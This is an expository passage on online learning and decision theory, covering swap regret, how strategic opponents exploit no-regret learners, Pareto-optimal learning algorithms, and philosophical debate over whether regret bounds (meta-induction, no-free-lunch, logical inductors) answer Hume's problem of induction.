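Suppose there are two moves, A and B. Copy A recommends A with probability 0.9, and copy B recommends A with probability 0.3. The learner plays A with probability 0.75, because 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.75. Playing A is then as likely as consulting copy A, so the learner can treat every play of A as if copy A had chosen the move. Since copy A does about as well as the best single replacement for A, no single replacement for A would have helped much.

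With n moves there are nⁿ replacement rules. If we count each as an expert, the earlier bound of √(T ln N / 2) becomes √(Tn ln n / 2). For 1,000 moves and a million rounds, this bound is about 58,800 points, or 0.059 per round, compared with 1,860 points for ordinary regret. The number of rounds needed to bring swap regret down to ε per round grows roughly in proportion to n/ε².

Two papers from 2023, *Fast swap regret minimization and applications to approximate correlated equilibria* and *From External to Swap Regret 2.0*, greatly reduced the dependence on n. *A Lower Bound on Swap Regret in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) summarizes their result as showing that about (log n)^(1/ε) rounds are enough, ignoring smaller factors in the exponent. For ε = 0.1, taking both formulas at face value, this is fewer than n/ε² rounds only when there are trillions of moves. A long game can have that many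 if each "move" is a complete plan for playing it.

According to *Full Swap Regret and Discretized Calibration* (2025), some such tradeoff is unavoidable when the moves have no special structure, because either the regret must grow like a power of n or the number of rounds must grow exponentially as the target ε shrinks. But if the learner picks a number from an interval and its losses are convex and don't change too abruptly, *Near-optimal Swap Regret Minimization for Convex Losses* (2026) shows how to achieve swap regret of roughly √T, even with infinitely many moves. The best earlier bound grew like T^(2/3). Ignoring constants and logarithms, this lowers the bound for a million rounds from 10,000 points to 1,000.

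### How an opponent can exploit small ordinary regret

A learner may face an opponent that knows its algorithm and plans ahead. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, compare the opponent's earnings with the *Stackelberg value*, the most it could earn per round by announcing a fixed strategy, possibly randomized, to which the learner then responds as well as it can. Under mild assumptions, an opponent can earn nearly this much from any Hannan-consistent learner by playing a suitable fixed strategy in every round. Against many common learners, it can earn more than the Stackelberg value.

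The following game is based on theirs. Each cell gives the opponent's reward and then the learner's.

| Opponent's move | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The opponent wants to play Bottom while the learner plays Right. But if the opponent uses a fixed strategy and plays Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Middle, and the opponent loses 2. If the opponent plays Bottom half the time or less, it can't average more than 0 whatever the learner does. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

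Suppose the learner uses exponential weights, and the opponent plays Top for the first half of a long series and Bottom for the second. During the first half, the learner comes to prefer Left, which does slightly better than Right, while Middle falls far behind. When the opponent switches to Bottom, Left soon loses its small lead. Middle now gains a point every round, but it needs almost the whole second half to make up its losses. In the meantime, Right has the highest total, so the learner plays it, and the opponent collects 2 per round, averaging nearly 1 over the whole series.

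The learner's ordinary regret is close to zero, because none of the three moves would have earned more than about 0 if played throughout. Its swap regret is about half a point per round, because it would have earned that much more by playing Middle whenever it played Right.

Deng and colleagues prove that small swap regret prevents this kind of exploitation. If the learner's swap regret is small, then in the rounds where it played Right, Right was close to the best response to the opponent's mix of moves. The opponent could have announced that mix as a fixed strategy, so the opponent can't have averaged much more than the Stackelberg value in those rounds. The same holds for the learner's other moves. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (Mansour, Mohri and colleagues, 2022) extends the analysis to learners with private information, such as how much they value an item at auction.

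A learner with only two moves is safe without this extra condition. Ordinary regret leaves out only one replacement rule, the one that exchanges the two moves, and that rule's gain is the sum of the gains from always playing one move and always playing the other. If neither of those gains is large, their sum isn't either. Small ordinary regret is also enough for safety when one player's gain is always the other's loss.

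*The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) shows that finding the best way to exploit a learner can be computationally hard. This hardness gives the learner little protection if a plan as simple as "Top, then Bottom" already works.

### Comparing whole learning algorithms

Preventing exploitation doesn't always benefit the learner. *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2024) cites contract problems in which both sides earn more if the learner uses an algorithm that the opponent can manipulate. The paper therefore applies the previous section's no-outperformance condition, *Pareto optimality*, to the algorithms themselves, with possible opponents in place of environments. The learner commits to an algorithm knowing its own rewards but not the opponent's, and the opponent then plays whatever sequence of moves is best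 for itself.

Every algorithm with small swap regret satisfies this condition, but exponential weights and its close relatives fail it in some games. By contrast, every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments.

The proof describes each algorithm by its *menu*, the set of long-run frequencies of pairs of moves that an opponent can bring about. All algorithms with small swap regret have the same menu, made up of the outcomes in which the learner best-responds to a fixed strategy, and mixtures of these. The menu of any other Hannan-consistent algorithm contains these outcomes and others that the opponent can choose. If that menu has finitely many corners, the algorithm is Pareto-optimal exactly when the added outcomes don't change which outcomes are worst for the learner. Infinitely many menus meet this condition, so it doesn't identify a single best algorithm.

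A learner with some idea of the opponent's goals can allow additional outcomes that it expects to benefit both sides. *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (2024) uses an algorithm with small swap regret as the fallback. *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2025) extends the theory to games with more complex strategies, using a version of swap regret called profile swap regret. Any algorithm whose profile swap regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds does worse against some opponent than one whose regret stays small.

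With several learners, protection is harder to achieve. In *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games*, Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026) imagine an online marketplace where sellers use programs to set prices and the owner tries to profit from how those programs learn. Even if each seller has small swap regret, the owner may gain by changing strategy over time. The sellers can jointly remove this advantage by steering play toward outcomes, or mixtures of outcomes, in which the owner's strategy is fixed and the sellers are in a Nash equilibrium among themselves. This requires them to compute a Nash equilibrium in every round. Collina and colleagues prove that the difficulty is unavoidable, because fast learners with both this protection and small ordinary regret could be used to compute Nash equilibria quickly with a randomized method.

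### What bidders allow

Far more outcomes are possible under the bidder criterion. A player's *pure maximin payoff* is the most it can guarantee with a single move, whatever the other player does. In the Prisoner's Dilemma of the previous section, this payoff is 0.2, which a player guarantees by defecting, while cooperating guarantees nothing. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a *folk theorem*, a result showing that a wide range of outcomes is possible. Whenever a set of long-run frequencies of pairs of moves gives each player more than its pure maximin payoff, two learners that both satisfy the bidder criterion can converge to frequencies as close to these as we like.

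This includes cooperating almost all the time. Suppose the two learners share a random signal that selects one of five kinds of round:

| Share of rounds | Moves of 1 and 2 | Rewards of 1 and 2 | Bidders tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | cooperate, cooperate | 0.6, 0.6 | none |
| 1% | cooperate, defect | 0, 1 | learner 1's bidders for cooperating |
| 1% | defect, defect | 0.2, 0.2 | learner 1's bidders for defecting |
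| 1% | defect, cooperate | 1, 0 | learner 2's bidders for cooperating |
| 1% | defect, defect | 0.2, 0.2 | learner 2's bidders for defecting |

Each learner gets an average reward of 0.59 and always estimates 0.5, so it doesn't overestimate. It rejects any bidder that promises more than 0.5. Whenever it tests such a bidder, the other learner is defecting, so the bidder gets at most 0.2 and its record falls by more than 0.3. If the learner keeps rejecting the bidder, the record goes to minus infinity, as coverage requires.

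In the folk theorems for repeated games, players cooperate because they expect to be punished later if they defect, as with tit-for-tat. Here neither learner responds to the other's earlier moves, and the criterion depends only on the current round's reward. Defecting looks bad to each learner because it defects only in rounds when the other does too. Neither learner observes that defecting would earn 1 in the other 96% of rounds.

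The construction therefore depends on tests that are unfair in the sense described in the section on bidders. Even a bidder that recommends cooperating and promises 0.55 fails its tests, although cooperating earns 0.6 in nearly every round. The construction also depends on a signal that the bidders can't predict. A bidder that knew which rounds were cooperative could recommend defecting in those rounds, promise 1, and promise nothing in the others. The learner would keep rejecting this bidder without testing its promises, and so would fail to cover it.

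Oesterheld and colleagues find the theorem attractive because it shows that learners can cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, where learners with small regret must defect. But it shows this only for some pairs of learners, and the pair in the proof is designed to produce that outcome. It doesn't establish that two learners running the auction would begin to cooperate.

The theorem also means that the criterion predicts very little. It guarantees each learner at least its pure maximin payoff in the limit, provided the class includes the bidders that always recommend the same move. In rock-paper-scissors, however, that payoff is 0, because any single move can lose. Ann could therefore win 99% of the rounds and Ben 1% while both satisfy the criterion, even though Ben could win a third of the rounds by choosing his moves at random. Small ordinary regret rules this out, because Ann must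 play some move in at least a third of the rounds, and Ben would do better by always playing the move that beats it.

Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether the frequencies with which their learners play each move converge to Nash or correlated equilibria. This can't hold for every learner that meets the criterion, because their theorem shows that such learners can converge to mutual cooperation, which is neither kind of equilibrium. A convergence proof would have to be restricted to particular learners, such as those that run the auction, or add a condition on how learners choose their tests.

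## Whether a guarantee relative to a class justifies trusting the learner

A learner can meet a no-outperformance condition and still forecast badly, as the mixture of two constant rain experts did, because the condition compares it only with hypotheses in one class, which somebody has to choose. Philosophers disagree about whether such a guarantee is a reason to trust the learner. Much of the debate concerns an attempt to use regret bounds to solve David Hume's problem of induction.

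### Hume's problem and Reichenbach's answer

*Induction* is the practice of projecting observed patterns onto unobserved cases. Hume argued in the 18th century that we can't justify it. Logic doesn't guarantee that the patterns will continue, and inferring from induction's past success that it will keep succeeding already uses induction. Schurz (2024), in *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations*, repeats Wesley Salmon's point that the same circular argument supports *counter-induction*, which predicts that patterns will break. Someone who uses counter-induction can infer from its past failures that it will now succeed.

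In the 1930s Hans Reichenbach tried to show something weaker, that induction works if anything does. His rule estimates that the long-run frequency of an event equals its frequency so far. If the frequency approaches a limit, the rule's estimates converge to that limit. If there is no limit, Reichenbach thought, no method can succeed. In *The meta-inductive justification of induction*, Sterkenburg considers the most damaging objection to be that this last claim is false. In a sequence of one 1, two 0s, four 1s, eight 0s and so on, the share of 1s swings between about one third and two thirds forever, but anyone who notices the doubling can predict every digit. We also can't rule out in advance that a clairvoyant could predict a sequence in which nobody else sees a pattern.

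Reichenbach replied that someone who uses induction would notice the clairvoyant's record and infer that the success will continue. He never worked this idea out.

### Schurz's argument

Regret bounds make the idea precise. Schurz calls it *meta-induction*, induction applied to the track records of methods instead of to events. A method is any expert whose forecasts the learner can see. The learner doesn't have to understand how the method works, so the class can include a clairvoyant. It can also include other ways of combining forecasts, so the learner doesn't need a third level of induction to choose among them.

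As Sterkenburg reconstructs it, the argument has three steps:

1. A learner that weights methods by their past success does nearly as well as the best of them, whatever happens. This is a mathematical theorem.
2. So far, ordinary induction about events has been the most successful method. This is an observation. Sterkenburg takes "ordinary induction" to mean the scientific method, competing with things like horoscopes.
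3. The learner in step 1 therefore now gives most weight to ordinary induction, so it is reasonable to follow ordinary induction.

For step 1, Schurz uses exponential weights. With m methods and n rounds, the regret per round is at most 1.77√(ln m / n), which is 0.085 for ten methods and 1,000 rounds. This bound holds on every sequence, so step 1 doesn't depend on the future resembling the past. It doesn't guarantee success, though, because the learner fails too if no method works.

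A condition on the limit alone would support every possible forecast for tomorrow, so Sterkenburg requires a bound for each number of rounds that applies equally to all methods. To get the best such bound, the learner must give every method the same starting weight.

### From a good record to today's forecast

Step 3 is the most disputed. A learner can give a method the most weight without following it. Suppose science competes with 100 other methods and leads each of them by 17 points after 1,000 rounds. With Schurz's learning rate, science has 25 times the weight of any one rival but only a fifth of the total weight. If science's forecast for rain is 0.9 and every rival's is 0.1, the learner's forecast is 0.26.

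With a lead of 48 points, science would have 99% of the weight, and the learner would forecast 0.89. Sterkenburg concludes that step 2 must be the much stronger claim that science has been the best method by far, and leaves open whether that is true. A lead of 48 points is only about 0.05 per round, which seems a modest requirement if somebody has kept score, but often nobody has, and people disagree about the record. Believers in an esoteric method presumably think it has worked, and Pitts (2023) notes in *Does Meta-induction Justify Induction* that the Stoics used the same kind of argument to defend both science and divination.

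Henderson (2023), in *Crossing Levels*, challenges the transfer of justification from meta-induction to ordinary induction. One difficulty is that a regret bound limits total regret, while step 3 concerns a single forecast. A learner well within its bound can ignore the leading method today, lose at most one extra point, and stay within it. So even a finite bound doesn't strictly require today's forecast to agree with science.

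Another difficulty is that any set of observations fits many patterns, as Nelson Goodman pointed out. In 2026, a method that predicts green emeralds forever has the same record as one that predicts green emeralds until 2030 and blue ones afterward. If both are in the class and started with equal weights, their weights are still equal, and the learner has no reason to expect emeralds in 2031 to be green. The regret bound still holds, because the learner will quickly shift its weight once their predictions differ. Schurz tried to avoid the problem by allowing only "qualitative" descriptions of events. Sterkenburg considers this reply weak and instead treats the scientific method as a single competitor, without trying to define it.

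Sterkenburg argues that even if all this succeeds, it justifies following science only for now. If horoscopes start to do better, the learner will switch to them. Schurz accepts this and compares it to the confirmation of scientific theories, which also depends on the evidence so far. He takes a second version of the objection more seriously, which is that the argument covers only the next event and not the distant future.

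Schurz answers it by having methods make forecasts over longer intervals. The events can be in the past, as long as nobody used them to design the methods. For example, one can test how well a method "predicts" ice ages, which come about every 100,000 years. Schurz argues that if the combined forecasts in many such tests depend only on how often an event has occurred, and not on when, we may believe that the same probabilities apply at other times. The tests must cover many different orderings of events, because otherwise someone could add a method that copies the frequency rule except on one untested ordering.

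This extends the argument to intervals like those in the record. Schurz concedes that it doesn't justify laws that hold forever. Nor does it justify belief in the unobserved things a theory postulates. A good record for Newton's laws is a reason to accept their predictions about planets, but not necessarily to believe in gravitational forces.

### New methods keep arriving

People will keep inventing methods, so a guarantee that covers only today's class may soon be out of date. In a follow-up, *The Metainductive Justification of Induction* (2022), Sterkenburg argues that Schurz's argument needs a kind of optimality that holds as the class grows. Eckhart Arnold had already objected that no learner can be optimal with respect to every infinite class.

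Schurz has extended the theorem to growing classes, provided that the number of methods grows less than exponentially with the number of rounds. If there are n² methods after n rounds, ln m / n still goes to zero. But if the number doubles every round, ln m / n stays at 0.69, and the bound is 1.47 per round, which is useless because no method can lose more than 1 per round. A class that doubles every round can include a method for each of the 2ⁿ possible sequences of n yes-or-no outcomes, and one of these methods will always have a perfect record.

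A new hypothesis also has no track record. If it is a program, the learner can run it on past data, but its inventor may have designed it to fit those data. If it is a clairvoyant, the learner can judge it only from the day it arrives. The guarantee then limits how much the learner loses from that day on by not following it, which is probably as much as one can ask.

For an infinite list of methods, the learner can use unequal starting weights, as in the section on experts. But this gives up the equal treatment that Sterkenburg's reading of step 1 requires.

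### No free lunch

In the 1990s David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved the *no-free-lunch theorems*, which Wolpert interpreted to mean that "all learning algorithms are equivalent" on average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, explain the idea with a bowl of oatmeal that is either tasty or not each morning. Over three days there are eight possible histories. A learning method guesses each day's result from the results of the previous days, and there are 128 such methods.

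Two learners both guess T on the first day. After that, one guesses the same as the day before, and the other guesses the opposite. A third learner forecasts the average of their guesses and loses half a point whenever the two disagree.

| Points lost | TTT | TTN | TNT | TNN | NTT | NTN | NNT | NNN | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as yesterday | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
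| Opposite of yesterday | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Average of the two | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |

Each of the 128 methods makes no errors on one history, one error on three, two errors on three, and three errors on one, so every method averages 1.5 errors across the eight histories. Combining methods doesn't improve this average.

The third learner still has an advantage because it is never more than one point behind the better of the first two methods, while each of those falls two points behind the other on two histories. Regret bounds are therefore compatible with the no-free-lunch theorems. They limit how far the learner can fall behind its rivals on any history, but they don't lower its average loss over all histories.

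It is also unclear why the average over all histories should matter. Averaging treats every history as equally likely, so after a hundred tasty bowls the next is still as likely to be bad as good. Sterkenburg and Grünwald agree with earlier critics that this amounts to assuming learning is impossible. Wolpert argued that anyone who prefers a particular algorithm must justify assuming a more favorable distribution. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that Wolpert hasn't justified the uniform one, or even the idea that the universe assigns probabilities to learning problems.

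Wolpert also claimed that Schurz's approach favors a prior that is friendly to induction. In *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, Schurz (2023) replies that meta-induction isn't tied to any particular prior, because the class can include a Bayesian forecaster with any prior as another method.

A weaker conclusion holds without averaging. Every method that maps data to predictions does badly in some situation where another method does well. In the example, "same as yesterday" gets every prediction wrong on NTN, which another of the 128 methods predicts perfectly.

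### Justification relative to a model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that this doesn't make all standard algorithms equally unjustified, because many of them need a *model* as well as data to produce an answer. The user supplies the model, which may be a hypothesis class or a Bayesian prior. We can then ask whether the algorithm makes good use of whatever model it receives.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald's main example is *empirical risk minimization*, which picks the hypothesis in the class that made the fewest errors on the data. Suppose the class contains 1,000 rules for classifying bowls of oatmeal by temperature, color and other features, and the data are 2,000 bowls drawn independently from a fixed source. The expected error rate of the chosen rule on new bowls is then within about 0.04 of the best rule's. The opposite algorithm picks the rule with the most errors, and its expected error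 rate is equally close to the worst rule's. So whatever class the user supplies, the user has a good reason to prefer empirical risk minimization if the best and worst rules' error rates differ enough. Sterkenburg and Grünwald know of no comparable condition under which the opposite algorithm would be preferable.

This result depends on the bowls being independent draws, whereas the regret bounds for exponential weights hold for any sequence. Both guarantees are relative to the class, so if all 1,000 rules are useless, the rule the algorithm picks is useless too.

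Sterkenburg and Grünwald don't claim to have answered Hume. The user still has to justify the model, perhaps with an earlier inference that relied on its own assumptions, and so on. They think this regress soon leads out of machine learning and back to the ordinary problem of induction. More flexible algorithms still require the user to justify a model. Structural risk minimization, for example, searches a series of classes and penalizes the more complex ones. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2026) concludes that the guarantees for this method are also relative to a restrictive model that the user must choose.

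### Does the choice of class assume the answer?

One might object that the justification comes entirely from the choice of class. Suppose the class for the oatmeal problem contains eight methods, one for each history, with equal weights. Whatever happens on the first two days, half the weight is on methods that predict T for the third day and half on methods that predict N. The learner therefore always forecasts 0.5, and the same happens with any number of days. It satisfies its regret bound, but the bound allows a regret of more than half a point per day. To learn anything, the learner must leave out some methods or give them less weight, and whoever chooses those methods has already chosen which patterns to favor.

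Other approaches to statistics face the same problem. According to *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026), a Bayesian introduces the necessary bias at the start, through the prior, while a frequentist introduces it gradually, through the choice of hypotheses to test. In *Solomonoff induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) describes a common Bayesian view that rationality requires coherent beliefs but doesn't settle the prior, and that every prior suits some circumstances and not others. So if choosing a class is a defect, so is choosing which hypotheses get positive prior probability.

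Regret bounds do have an advantage over the usual Bayesian guarantee. Sterkenburg separates two claims about the same Bayesian mixture:

- *Reliability*: if the data come from one of the distributions in the class, the mixture's forecasts converge to the true probabilities, with probability 1.
- *Optimality*: the mixture satisfies the regret bound for logarithmic loss, whatever the data.

Reliability requires the class to contain the truth, so choosing the class means making a claim about the world. The class only has to contain the alternatives we care about if the goal is optimality. We can judge this much better, because we know more about which methods we could use than about how nature works.

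Sterkenburg considers taking this idea to its limit. Any method we could carry out is presumably computable, though nature may not be, so a class containing every computable predictor would omit no usable alternative. But by the diagonal argument in the section on choosing the class, a learner that is optimal for this class would not itself be usable.

Classes with a time limit come closer to this goal, because the available computing time determines the class, without any opinion about which patterns are likely. But the learner still has to choose an order or a set of weights.

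In criticizing Bayesian priors, Schurz notes that for any finite amount of evidence, some prior is biased enough to prevent learning from it. Suppose a forecaster gives a weight of 10^−40 to "it is always sunny" and the remaining weight to "each day is a fair coin toss". After 100 sunny days, the odds in favor of "always sunny" have grown by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30, but they are still ten billion to one against. The forecaster therefore still gives tomorrow a 50% chance of sun. The forecaster has lost 69 points, which is within the regret bound of ln(1/w) = 92, where w is the initial weight on "always sunny", so the bound doesn't rule out a learner with this prior.

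Equal weights would solve the problem in this case, but what counts as equal depends on how we divide up the methods. An astrologer who enters a hundred slightly different horoscopes gets a hundred times the starting weight. The extra entries hardly change the regret bound but can greatly change the early forecasts.

### Inexploitable prices as a market

Garrabrant and colleagues construct a logical inductor by simulating a market of traders. One can also prove a converse, that any prices that meet their criterion are the prices of some market that includes every efficiently computable trader. With a single trader, the proof is short:

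1. Give the trader a finite budget. Since the trader can't exploit the learner's prices, its gains stay below some limit, say $50, in every plausible world.
2. Add a second trader that takes the opposite side of each order. It loses exactly what the first one gains, so it never loses more than $50.
3. Give the second trader a budget of more than $50. It can then always pay, and at the learner's prices the two traders' orders cancel out.

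If the first trader could exploit the prices, its gains would have no limit, and the second trader would eventually go broke whatever its budget.

To cover the whole class, we add up all the traders' orders and let one opponent take the other side. Each trader's gains have some limit, so we can scale down trader k's orders until it never gains more than 2^(−k) dollars. The opponent then loses at most $1 in total. Giving the traders a finite total budget wouldn't be enough to limit the opponent's losses, because there is no common limit on how many times over the traders can multiply their money.

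Much depends on how the opponent trades. If it only placed the opposite of the other traders' orders at every possible price, the orders would cancel at any prices, not just the learner's. To fix this, we can have it also buy p − q shares of each sentence, or sell if this is negative, where p is the learner's price and q is the market's. The orders then cancel only when q equals p. But the opponent has to know the learner's prices already, and it need not be efficiently computable or have sensible beliefs.

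The theorem is similar to those showing that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms can be described as maximizing expected utility, even if they never calculate a utility. It describes every learner the criterion permits, including those that work nothing like a market, but it adds no reason to trust them. Even the logical inductor mentioned earlier, which prices every sentence at zero for the first 10^100 days, corresponds to such a market, in which the opponent gives away shares in theorems during those days.
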